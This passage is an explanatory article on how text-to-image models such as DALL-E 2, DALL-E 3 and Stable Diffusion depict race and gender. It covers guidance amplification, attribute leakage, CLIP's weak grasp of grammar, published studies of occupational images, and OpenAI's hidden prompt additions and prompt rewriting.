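Here xₜ is the noisy picture at step t, c is the caption and ∅ is an empty caption. ε is the network's prediction of the noise, ε̂ is the prediction the software uses, and s is a number called the guidance scale. In DALL-E 2's decoder, c includes the image embedding as well as the caption.

If the network predicts 0.5 for one pixel without the caption and 0.6 with it, the software uses 0.5 at s = 0, ignoring the caption. It uses 0.6 at s = 1 and 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 at s = 3. *Generative Models* (2026) says that when s is above 1, the model "actively shifts away" from what it would have drawn without the caption.

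Guidance can exaggerate a stereotype for the same reason that it strengthens an added word. Roughly, it multiplies the probability of each picture by (P(x | c) / P(x))ˢ, so pictures that are more common with the caption than without it gain the most. Suppose half of all pictures of people show men, but 80% of those with "lawyer" in the caption do. At s = 1, the model draws a man 80% of the time. At s = 3, which Nichol and colleagues used for some of GLIDE's pictures, men get a weight of 0.5 × 1.6³ and women 0.5 × 0.4³, so the model draws a man about 98% of the time. If the prompt contains "female", the same arithmetic favours women.

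This effect should have been weaker in DALL-E 2 than in GLIDE, because DALL-E 2's prior set the main content before the decoder's guidance took effect. In the published tests, people judged DALL-E 2's sets of pictures more diverse than GLIDE's about 70% of the time, and the team got DALL-E 2's best score on a standard test of image quality with a decoder scale of only 1.25. At that scale, the share of men in the example would be 85%.

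The prior also strengthened the prompt's effect by producing two image embeddings and keeping the one that matched the text embedding better. If 80% of its embeddings for "a firefighter, female" represented a woman, and those always matched better than the others, choosing the better of two would raise the share to 96%. The 80% is also an invented figure, but the example shows why a single added word could reliably change the person in the image.

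### Why the clothes and the setting change too

An image embedding describes the whole picture and has no separate part for the face. Ramesh and colleagues showed how a change of wording affects it, using a photograph of a Victorian house. They calculated the difference between the text embeddings for "a photo of a victorian house" and "a photo of a modern house". They then moved the photograph's embedding in that direction, and the decoder drew a modern house. The same method turned a winter landscape into an autumn one, which requires changing the trees, the ground and the light.

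The direction for "female" or "black" likewise depends on everything that tends to differ between pictures with and without the word in their captions. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found that lighter-skinned people in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, appeared more often indoors and near furniture, while darker-skinned people appeared more often outdoors and near vehicles. If a model learned from such pictures, adding "black" to a prompt might change the setting even if the user wanted only a different face.

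*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) found that gender words in Stable Diffusion prompts changed the objects and layout of the picture as well as the people. For example, men and women were shown with different musical instruments. Pictures from prompts that didn't mention gender resembled those from masculine prompts more than those from feminine ones. Stable Diffusion lacks DALL-E 2's separate prior, which predicts an image embedding, so that prior can't be the only cause of such changes.

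DALL-E 2 showed the same tendency with words for style, which also changed the clothes and the room. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a coffee shop in the manner of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha looked like a lady's parlour, with a woman in a long period dress. When the prompt asked for the same scene as a Miyazaki anime film, the character usually wore a casual sweatshirt.

In a prompt about the past, an added word could therefore affect more than the historical accuracy of who was shown. Adding "South Asian" to "a medieval English knight" might also change the armour or the castle, or it might produce a South Asian man in entirely English armour. OpenAI's rule did not control which of these happened.

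### Keywords and grammar

A reader of "a person holding a sign that says black" can tell from the word order what "black" refers to. CLIP is poor at this. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on pictures with two possible captions, one correct and one with the adjectives swapped. For a picture of a crouched cat and an open door, the wrong caption described an open cat and a crouched door. In more than 28,000 such cases, CLIP scored the correct caption higher only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The "bag of words" in the title is a representation that records which words occur but not how they fit together.

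Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the training task. CLIP only has to pick out a picture's caption from the others in the same batch. If just one picture shows a horse eating grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify it, even if the caption says the grass is eating the horse. In a related test, the researchers shuffled the words in the captions, and most models still matched captions with pictures almost as accurately as before. A network that ignores grammar can therefore do almost as well in training as one that uses it.

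Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) correct this account in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour from CLIP's embeddings of scenes with two coloured objects. On one set of scenes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text, compared with 12% for guessing. But CLIP itself picked the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. Both embeddings therefore recorded which colour belonged to which object, but in ways that didn't correspond to each other. Adjusting the text embeddings with a linear formula improved the matching.

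DALL-E 2's prior could have learned a similar correction, since it produced image embeddings from text. But Ramesh and colleagues found that the errors persisted without text. When they encoded a picture of coloured objects with CLIP and had the decoder redraw it, the colours sometimes ended up on the wrong objects. They suspected that the image embedding didn't explicitly link attributes to objects. The result from Koishigarina and colleagues suggests that the decoder may have received this information but not used it reliably, although the two teams used different CLIP models.

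The decoder also received the prompt directly, through a second text encoder inherited from GLIDE. The team hoped this would help it with the parts of language that CLIP missed, but it helped little. Google's rival model, Imagen, instead encoded its prompts with a large language model called T5. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculate that this is why Imagen did better with prompts that combine several objects and attributes. Early tests in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) also suggested that DALL-E 2 had trouble with negation, where one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt.

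### Words that affect the wrong thing

Attribute leakage occurs when a word affects parts of the picture it was not meant to describe. In Swimmer963's early tests of DALL-E 2, a request for a girl with pink hair often also produced pink clothes or pink walls, and Captain America and Iron Man tended to blend when they appeared together.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, measured leakage with pairs of prompts. They generated 12 pictures for "a fish and a gold ingot", and all 12 showed a golden fish. None of the 12 pictures for "a fish and an ingot" showed one, so the word "gold" must have caused the change. Across six such pairs, the unintended property appeared in 97.2% of the pictures when the prompt contained the word and in 15.2% when it didn't.

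One of the six pairs involved gender. The leaked property was evidently that the person was a woman, and it appeared in 11 of 12 pictures for "a lady bug and a person", compared with 6 of 12 for "a bug and a person". The word "lady" in the insect's name therefore seems to have made the person more likely to be a woman. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the pair is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the much clearer result for the fish.

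Sometimes a word's second meaning appeared in the image even though the word wasn't in the prompt. Rassin and colleagues asked for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird", a description of a crane, and a construction site. DALL-E 2 drew the bird and a construction crane. When they used just "bird" instead of the description, the construction crane didn't appear. The second meaning seems to have come from the concept rather than the letters, so it is hard to prevent by choosing words carefully.

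A leaked word can also have its intended effect. Rassin and colleagues point out that in ordinary language each word has one role in a sentence. In "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", the bat can be an animal or sports equipment, but not both. DALL-E 2 drew both in 11 of 12 pictures. The signs in Richard Zhang's tests, where the writing matched the person, may well be another example of one word having two roles.

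CLIP also easily confuses an object with a written word, which may have contributed to the signs. In a test by Ramesh and colleagues, a picture of an apple labeled "iPod" scored 99.98% for "iPod" and almost nothing for the apple. If CLIP treats the written word "black" as a good match for the word in the prompt, a sign reading "BLACK" satisfies the prompt nearly as well as a Black person does. However, the decoder never drew an iPod from the apple picture's embedding, so it could still distinguish the two objects.

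Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts to provoke these errors, so their percentages don't measure how often leakage happened in ordinary use. They found less leakage in Stable Diffusion and none in preliminary tests of a much smaller imitation of DALL-E. They suspect that these models only looked better because they often failed to follow the prompt. If so, leakage might not disappear as models improve at following prompts.

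In DALL-E 3, a word describing one person could still change how another looked. OpenAI tested a prompt for a dimly lit concert that gave the race of a man playing the guitar but not of a woman playing the violin. When the prompt described the guitarist as "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but "African" had no such effect on her. OpenAI published only a handful of pictures and didn't explain the difference. Stating the violinist's race as well should reduce the problem, since OpenAI found that more specific prompts reduced such biases, and Rassin and colleagues found that the errors they studied rarely occurred when a prompt was explicit.

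Words for race can also change the composition of a picture. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave DALL-E 3 lists of races, or of genders and races, to use for pictures of people with successful careers. In 93 of 200 cases, DALL-E 3 drew two panels showing a person before and after their success. Both panels were meant to show the same person, but in 14 pictures the skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter.

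### What captions leave out

People rarely mention the colour when they caption a photograph of yellow bananas, because they assume that bananas are yellow. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) defines human reporting bias as the gap between what a picture contains and what people choose to mention. A network trained on captions learns this gap too, because the word "yellow" appears mostly with things that could have been another colour.

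The same thing happens with race. Zhao and colleagues found that COCO's caption writers mentioned race for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, 18 times as often. In more than a quarter of the captions that described someone as white, the writer also mentioned a person of another race. Linguists call the unstated default "unmarked" and the exception "marked". According to *Marked Personas* (2023), American texts usually leave out the race of white people, and masculinity is the unmarked default for gender.

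CLIP has learned some of this habit. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP tended to match the plain label "person" with white and male faces. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared the scores for "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" on white faces from three collections. The plain caption scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the faces. In two of the collections, it scored higher much less often for Black and Asian faces. CLIP therefore treats white as the default only to a degree, and in one collection it usually scored the caption that named race higher for white faces.

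Reporting bias would have made some of OpenAI's added words stronger than others. "Black" had a strong effect, because images whose captions use the word for a person nearly always show someone the model would otherwise have been unlikely to draw. "White" would have changed the images less, since the model mostly drew white people anyway.

A phrase can also be neutral in English but not in an image model. Everyone has a skin colour, but people mostly mention it when it departs from what they expect.

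### Asking for fairness in a sentence

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, tested whether a model could vary its pictures when the prompt didn't specify whom to draw. They added phrases such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to prompts about jobs, clothes and weddings, 246 prompts in all. They used three models that anyone could run, Stable Diffusion, minDALL-E and DALL-E-mini, the last two of which are different models from DALL-E 2.

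For each job, they counted the pictures of men and of women. They added up the gaps between the two counts and divided by the total number of pictures:

diversity score = Σ |men − women| / Σ (men + women).

A score of 0 means equal numbers of men and women for every job, and a score of 1 means that each job had only men or only women. The table gives the scores based on CLIP's counts.

| Words added to "a photo of a [job]" | minDALL-E | DALL-E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
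|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [job] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "if all genders can be a [job]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The "irrespective" wording helped in all three models, but the sentence about compassion, which has nothing to do with gender, helped DALL-E-mini even more. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding anything unusual to the prompt. CLIP agreed with human judges about gender only 78–85% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

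When Bansal and colleagues removed only the words "irrespective of their gender" from prompts for DALL-E-mini, the usual stereotypes returned, with men as police officers and women wearing make-up. This suggests that the phrase caused most of the change. Why it had this effect is less clear, because the full phrase appeared only once in the training captions they searched. The phrase sometimes reversed the bias instead of removing it, as when Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers. Stable Diffusion's pictures also got worse with the phrase. For two of the jobs, human judges accepted an average of 8.5 pictures as good with the original prompt but only 3 with the phrase added.

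Fraser and colleagues tried the skin-colour version of this wording on DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL in their pilot study *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*. They used six prompts for "a photo portrait", in three pairs. One prompt in each pair had a stereotype of lighter skin and the other a stereotype of darker skin:

- a wealthy person and a low-income person
- a lawyer and a felon
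- a person wearing a suit and a person wearing a basketball jersey

The three researchers ran each prompt in three versions: unchanged, with "if all individuals can be [X] irrespective of skin color" added, and with only the words "skin color" added. Twelve pictures for each of the 18 resulting prompts makes 216. This must be the number for each system, not for the whole dataset as the paper states, because three systems would produce 648. The researchers rated every picture as showing lighter, medium or darker skin, and their ratings agreed closely.

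Without added words, all three systems followed the stereotypes, although DALL-E 2 did so less strongly than the others, presumably because of OpenAI's hidden words. The long phrase made the people in the lighter-skinned groups darker, as intended. For "lawyer", it went too far in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, where every picture then showed a darker-skinned person. The phrase didn't make felons lighter. Midjourney had drawn slightly more dark-skinned than light-skinned felons at first, and the phrase's request to disregard skin colour increased the imbalance.

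The bare words "skin color" had much the same effect as the full sentence. This suggests that the systems were responding to a keyword that usually accompanies pictures of darker-skinned people rather than following the grammar, since only the full phrase "irrespective of skin color" is a request for variety. Fraser and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures that many image models learned from, and "skin color" did mostly return pictures of darker-skinned people. "Gender" mostly returned the covers of gender studies textbooks, which may be why a similar phrase about gender gave less clear results.

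Twelve pictures per prompt is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately chose prompts with a known bias. OpenAI's software may also have added words to some of the DALL-E 2 prompts, and the words "skin color" might have affected whether it did so. But Midjourney and Stable Diffusion showed the same pattern, so these additions are unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Overshooting in newer models

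Newer models have better text encoders, but requests for diversity can still overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that explicitly asked for diversity. It tested five models on five occupations, with ten pictures for each combination.

The share of women rose to 100% in seven of the 25 combinations. Grok-2 went from no women to only women for both CEOs and software engineers, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo did the same for athletes. DALL-E 3 went from 70% to 100% for CEOs. In other combinations, the share fell. Women went from 100% to 40% of the nurses drawn by Google's Imagen 4.0, which is closer to an even split, and from 56% to 33% of the CEOs drawn by FLUX.1-dev, which is further from one. Race sometimes changed completely too. All of Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses were white with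 the plain prompt and Black with the diversity instructions, and its teachers went from all white to all Asian.

With ten pictures, a result of 100% may be partly luck. A model that drew women 85% of the time would produce ten women out of ten about once in five tries. But luck can't explain a jump from none to ten. DALL-E 3's results are harder to interpret because its system rewrites prompts before drawing, and 80% of the CEOs it drew were already Asian without the instructions.

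The overshooting most likely happens because diversity is a property of a set of pictures, but these models draw each picture separately. A single portrait of a CEO can't be diverse, but the model can draw the kind of person who tends to appear in pictures with captions about diversity. If it does that every time, the set becomes uniform again. Guidance makes this worse by strengthening whatever the caption favours. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, Stable Diffusion sometimes put several people in one picture instead.

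OpenAI's method for DALL-E 2 avoided this problem. The software created variety by choosing words at random, so the image model only had to respond to a plain word such as "black" or "female". The added word could also make skin either lighter or darker. Adding "white" to "a felon" would probably make the person lighter, which the sentence about disregarding skin colour failed to do.

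## How much the people in DALL-E 2's images changed

OpenAI published only one measurement of the effect of its added words. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't report how many users it asked, which prompts they tried, or how often they called the images diverse before the change.

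The main limitation of the twelvefold figure is that it has no baseline. A probability can't exceed 100%, so if the figure is a ratio of probabilities, users had previously called the images diverse at most about 8% of the time. That confirms how little variety the default depictions had, but the figure is much less informative about the new images, because rises from 1% to 12% and from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold.

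It is also unclear what users counted as diverse. Suppose they judged sets of four images and counted a set as diverse if it showed at least one person who wasn't a white man. If each image shows such a person with probability r, a set counts as diverse with probability 1 − (1 − r)⁴. OpenAI's twelvefold increase could then be a rise from 1% to 12% of sets, which means that r rose from 0.25% to about 3%, a change few users would notice. It could also be a rise from 8% to 96% of sets, which means that r rose from 2% to 55% and the change would be obvious.

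There is little doubt about the direction of the change, since even Offert and Phan accepted that users would have seen a real improvement. But they didn't count images either, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from studies that did.

### Pictures of doctors

The most favourable result for DALL-E 2 comes from May 2023, when medical researchers generated 2,400 images of surgeons, 800 each with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Their prompt was "a photo of the face of a", followed by one of eight surgical specialties. Seven reviewers judged the race and gender of each person, and the researchers compared the results with figures for surgeons in the United States.

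Women made up 15.9% of the surgeons in DALL-E 2's images, and non-white people made up 22.6%. The real shares among fully trained surgeons were 14.7% and 22.8%, so chance could easily explain the differences. None of Midjourney's surgeons and 1.8% of Stable Diffusion's were women. Fewer than 1% of the surgeons in either of those systems' images were non-white.

DALL-E 2's images matched surgical trainees less closely. Among trainees, 35.8% were women and 37.4% were non-white, so the images reflected a profession shaped by decades of past hiring.

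The close match with practising surgeons was probably a coincidence. OpenAI weighted its added words by the world's population, which is about half female and mostly non-white. If the software had changed every prompt, DALL-E 2's surgeons would have been far more varied than real ones. Changing only some prompts would give a mix between that and what DALL-E 2 produced from unchanged prompts.

A rough calculation shows how many. Let q be the share of images that the software changed. Assume that half of the changed images showed women, and that the unchanged ones had as few women as Stable Diffusion's. The share of women is then

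(1 − q) × 1.8% + q × 50%,

which equals 15.9% when q is about 29%. The same calculation for non-white people gives 26%, using the invented weight of 15% for "white" from the knight example. One rule acting on both race and gender should give similar answers, and it does, which is some evidence that the added words were at work. At these rates, the chance of at least one wrong knight in a set of four would be about 70%. However, all of this assumes that DALL-E 2's own defaults were as skewed as Stable Diffusion's, and nobody outside OpenAI could check that.

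The researchers also made 1,200 images with prompts that named the United States, Nigeria or China. Naming Nigeria or China produced more non-white surgeons but didn't change the share of women. A word for race or place evidently doesn't reliably vary gender, so OpenAI needed words for both race and gender.

Later studies of doctors were less favorable to DALL-E 2. For *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*, Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024) used it on 1 February 2024 to make 200 images from prompts such as "photo of a doctor in the United States". In these images, 90% of the doctors were white and 79% were men, compared with 63% and 62% of real American physicians. DALL-E 2 still drew the most women of the five generators they tested. Women made up between 0% and 8% of the doctors drawn by the other four.

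The words "in the United States" may explain part of the difference from the surgeons. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that models like CLIP associate American identity with whiteness. OpenAI may also have been adding words less often by then.

Two further studies used pictures that their authors labelled "ChatGPT DALL-E 2". *Beyond the stereotypes* (Gisselbaek, Minsart et al., 2024) covered anaesthetists, and *Representation of intensivists' race/ethnicity, sex, and age by artificial intelligence* (Gisselbaek, Suppan et al., 2024) covered intensivists, the doctors who run intensive care units. The table compares all four results with the American workforce.

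| Doctors shown | Images made in | Generator, as labelled | Women: images / reality | Non-white: images / reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | May 2023 | DALL-E 2 | 15.9% / 14.7% | 22.6% / 22.8% |
| Anaesthetists | January 2024 | ChatGPT DALL-E 2 | 28.3% / 29.8% | 35.8% / 38.9% |
| Physicians | February 2024 | DALL-E 2 | 21% / 38% | 10% / 37% |
| Intensivists | May–June 2024 | ChatGPT DALL-E 2 | 17.3% / 32.2% | 39% / 44.9% |

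The label "ChatGPT DALL-E 2" is doubtful. OpenAI used DALL-E 3 when it added an image generator to ChatGPT in 2023, so these pictures probably came from the newer model and may not be evidence about DALL-E 2.

The images of intensivists would fit OpenAI's original rule poorly. Men made up 82.7% of the intensivists overall, but the share varied by specialty. Only one of the 100 surgical intensivists was a woman, compared with 48 of the 100 paediatric ones. If software had changed 29% of the images regardless of specialty, about 15 of the surgical intensivists should have been women. The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender, because the two reviewers initially disagreed about race in a quarter of the images and about gender in only 6%.

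### Pictures from the API

Researchers who used DALL-E 2 through its API found much stronger skews. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues at Hugging Face and Leipzig University, is the source of the figure of 97% white-looking men for prompts such as "CEO". In early 2023 the team asked DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 occupations.

A captioning program described each image. Of the captions that mentioned a gender, 20% described women for DALL-E 2, compared with 38% and 33% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Women held 47% of the real jobs, averaged across the occupations.

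Luccioni and colleagues were reluctant to assign a race or gender to people who don't exist, so they also used an indirect measure. They generated images from prompts that stated an identity, such as "a Black woman at work", and used software to sort them into 24 clusters by similarity. Then they checked which clusters the images generated for each occupation resembled. In the fifth of occupations with the fewest women, where women held 7.5% of the real jobs, only 1.4% of DALL-E 2's images fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". In the middle fifth, where women held about 47% of the jobs, the figure was 6% for DALL-E 2 and 32% for the older Stable Diffusion.

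This is the opposite of the result for surgeons, where DALL-E 2 drew far more women than Stable Diffusion. It also conflicts with the estimate that OpenAI's software changed more than a quarter of the images. At that rate, women should have appeared in roughly 15% of the images even for the most male-dominated jobs. The clusters are a crude measure and surely miss some women, but they would have to miss about nine in ten to explain the difference.

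Naik and Nushi of Microsoft also used the API for *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*. DALL-E 2 drew no Black people for 72% of the occupations they tested, about twice the figure for Stable Diffusion. Almost none of its CEOs were women. Naik and Nushi analysed 50 images per occupation, so software that changed 29% of images should have produced about seven female CEOs. The chance of getting at most one would have been less than 0.5%.

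The simplest explanation is that OpenAI added words to prompts on its own website but not in the API. The company announced the technique four months before it opened the API, and the firms paying for the API may well have wanted their prompts left unchanged. The garbled "East Asia" sign from October 2023 suggests that OpenAI was still adding words somewhere. This explanation fits all the findings if the images of surgeons came from the website.

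That remains a guess, because OpenAI never said whether the API added words. The prompts also differed ("photo of the face of" a surgeon versus "photo portrait" of one), and small changes in wording can greatly change what an image model produces by default. Fraser and colleagues, who used yet another set of prompts, found DALL-E 2's stereotypes less extreme than those of rival models.

Naik and Nushi also tested prompts that specified gender or race. For "male childcare worker", about 5% of DALL-E 2's images showed women. For "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator", at least 9% showed white people. Such words usually worked, so a hidden word in the API would have visibly changed the images of CEOs.

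But adding a word to the prompt had side effects. Naik and Nushi compared the images with photographs from a search engine, using a standard score for the similarity of two image collections. The images tended to look less like real photographs when the prompt asked for the gender that DALL-E 2 rarely drew in that job. The prompt "female announcer" also produced mostly women of East Asian appearance, so specifying gender introduced a new racial skew.

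### What outsiders could not switch off

None of these studies isolates the effect of the added words. DALL-E 2 also differs from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in its training pictures, filters and network. Comparing its images with real surgeons shows whether the images match the workforce, but not why.

A proper test would compare images made from the same prompts and the same starting noise, with and without the added words. OpenAI could have run it quickly, but outsiders had no way to turn the words off. Stating a race and gender in the prompt should have stopped the software from adding any, but it would also have replaced the default depiction the test was meant to measure.

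These studies couldn't compare images from before and after the July 2022 change because they began months later, when the old version was gone. The next best test would have been to run identical prompts on the website and through the API on the same day, but none of the studies did this. Even then, a difference would have been hard to interpret. Luccioni and colleagues note that they couldn't control for hidden changes to their prompts, or even be sure they were using the same model from one day to the next.

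The evidence suggests that DALL-E 2 produced more varied people than competing models did in some settings, and the words OpenAI added to prompts are the most likely reason. But the effect was too inconsistent for a single number such as "12 times" to describe it.

### Was it only a sticking plaster?

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that OpenAI's change was "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased while "the social component" stayed the same. Wachter thinks the real problem is the culture that produced the training data. Offert and Phan object on political grounds, arguing that the method hides racial injustice instead of confronting it. They compare it to corporate diversity policies that let a company continue as before.

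Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, reach a similar conclusion from tests of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E: "We cannot prompt-engineer our way to a more just, equitable future." Their DALL-E examples show stereotypes that remained despite the added words. An African man stood next to a more run-down house than an American man did. A "blond woman leading a meeting" was shown leading it, but a disabled woman described as leading a meeting was shown only attending. The prompt "happy family" produced married heterosexual couples with children. These are single examples, so they don't show how common the problem was. But OpenAI's words described only race and gender, so no choice of weights would have corrected the difference between the houses or the disabled woman's role.

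Adding a race to a prompt can put more Black people in the images while the model still draws them less flatteringly than white people. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, using prompts that stated race or nationality but never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with programs trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. White faces scored higher than Black faces in every system on both of their main measures. Because the programs may be biased, the team also ran them on photographs of real people, where the gap was about half as large or less.

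The reply to the critics is that users see a model's images, not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Casey Fiesler likewise remarked that the output is what matters. If a teacher asks for images of four scientists and two of them are women, it makes no difference to the class whether a hidden word or a better dataset put them there. Search engines have also long varied their results for vague queries, and no one expected them to change what is on the web first.

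The critics' own account of the harm supports this reply. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, hardened people's ideas about social groups. If exposure causes the harm, even a crude method that changes what people see reduces it.

The reply fails when people use the model for something other than making images. Naik and Nushi note that developers also use a model's internal representations to classify images or answer questions about them, and adding a word to an image prompt doesn't affect those uses. The reply also fails wherever the software that adds the words doesn't run, which may have included the API.

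Wachter is right that the added words changed nothing about society, but that is a lot to expect of an image generator. A fairer complaint is that an easy fix can remove the pressure to find a better one. In this case some pressure remained, since OpenAI did adjust its data filters for DALL-E 3. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) still left open whether changing prompts would be enough or whether developers would have to fix the training data.

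### Default depictions in 2026

Newer image models still have the problem. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna made 3,200 images with two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The four prompts were worded about as neutrally as possible, and each ended with "photorealistic". Software classified 96.9% of the people in the OpenAI images and 95.9% of those in the Google images as white. The two models defaulted to opposite genders, as the table shows.

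| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Each percentage is based on 400 images, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt raised the share of women in the images from almost none to a large majority, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between DALL-E 2 studies that used different prompts.

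The figures for race depend on how well the software recognises it. People in the images from Google's model had noticeably darker skin on average than those from OpenAI's, yet the software labelled nearly everyone from both models white and found no Black or Asian people in 1,600 images from Google's. It may have applied the white label too often, but make-up and warm lighting could also have darkened the measured skin. The images came through APIs, as in the DALL-E 2 studies that found the strongest skews, so people using the companies' own apps may see different results.

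*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the race of people in three other models' images with American census data. The study used 150 prompts that hint at race without stating it, such as "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Chen", and generated 100 images for each. An AI model classified the people's race. It agreed with human reviewers almost as often as they agreed with each other, but it was unreliable for Hispanic people.

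Their main measure is the total variation distance between the mix of races in the images, P, and the mix in the census, Q:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over the racial categories x. It gives the share of images that would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. If 60% of a city's residents are white but 80% of the people in the images are, the distance is 0.2. The averages were 0.31 for Flux Schnell, 0.31 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

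All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast was the worst, with only 172 in the whole test, or about 1% of its images. Its share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where they made up more than 5% of the real group.

Stable Diffusion had the highest distance for a different reason. It drew fewer white people than the census would predict and many more Asian people, including among CEOs. Mucher and colleagues note that this is closer to the world's population, so Stable Diffusion might have done best by the standard OpenAI chose for DALL-E 2.

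## The same idea in DALL-E 3 and Gemini

DALL-E 2's software added words to a prompt regardless of what the rest of the prompt implied. For DALL-E 3, which came out in October 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, to add them. GPT-4 had learned from enough text to connect "medieval English knight" with white men, so in principle it could identify which prompts left race and gender open.

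With DALL-E 3, users described a picture to ChatGPT instead of writing to the image model directly. GPT-4 then wrote the image prompt, a method called prompt rewriting. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) describes asking for "a super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". ChatGPT turned this into four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and added details such as yachts in the harbour.

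Users could click on a picture to read its longer prompt. This removed much of the secrecy of 2022, since someone who got an unexpected knight could check whether ChatGPT had asked for one. But ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts stayed hidden.

### Grounding and over-grounding

In an early trial of DALL-E 3 with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found that the people in the pictures tended by default to be white, young and female. In response, the company changed ChatGPT's instructions so that the prompts it rewrote described more varied people.

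OpenAI called this "grounding", which means making a prompt more specific so that the image model has less to fill in. "A cat dancing to music" is ungrounded, while "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" specifies the cat's colour and the kind of music. The system was supposed to rewrite only ungrounded prompts. For "a portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT would choose a race and gender for each vet and write them into the description.

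ChatGPT wrote all four prompts together, so it could make them differ from each other. This gave the method an advantage over both DALL-E 2's random draws and a plain request for diversity in the prompt.

OpenAI also stopped presenting the world's population as its standard. It wrote that its choice might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". The company described its approach more frankly than in 2022, but again did not mention historical periods.

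Rewriting introduced a new kind of error that OpenAI called over-grounding, in which ChatGPT changed details the user had given or added ones that didn't belong. Sometimes it put extra people into a scene or gave human traits to nonhuman things. In OpenAI's best example, the picture was meant to show tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes. The rewritten prompt placed a middle-aged Filipino man "with tan skin and curly dark hair" among the potato citizens, next to a young white woman with freckles.

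Even a sensible addition could change more than the person. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a prompt for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background also changed. The word "Asian" had similarly affected the violinist beside the guitarist.

OpenAI measured how well several versions of the system followed its guidelines. Some versions used tuned instructions to ChatGPT, and some used a second language model to rewrite ChatGPT's prompt again. The second model was either GPT-4 or a version of the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the task. The table gives the scores, where higher is better.

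| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0. Tuning the instructions had gained only 3.2 points, while adding a second rewriter gained more than 10, even with the original instructions. OpenAI knew the second rewriter would bring the system closer to its own idea of good behaviour, but left it out because an extra model would have made the system slower and more complicated.

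The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that OpenAI didn't list, and the company warned that they are only meaningful relative to each other, so they don't show how often the released version made mistakes. Part of the evaluation tested whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them. OpenAI didn't say whether any of these prompts were about the past. If its testers had classed "a medieval English knight" as underspecified, a system could have scored higher by adding a race or gender that made the image less historically accurate.

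### The instruction to name descent and gender

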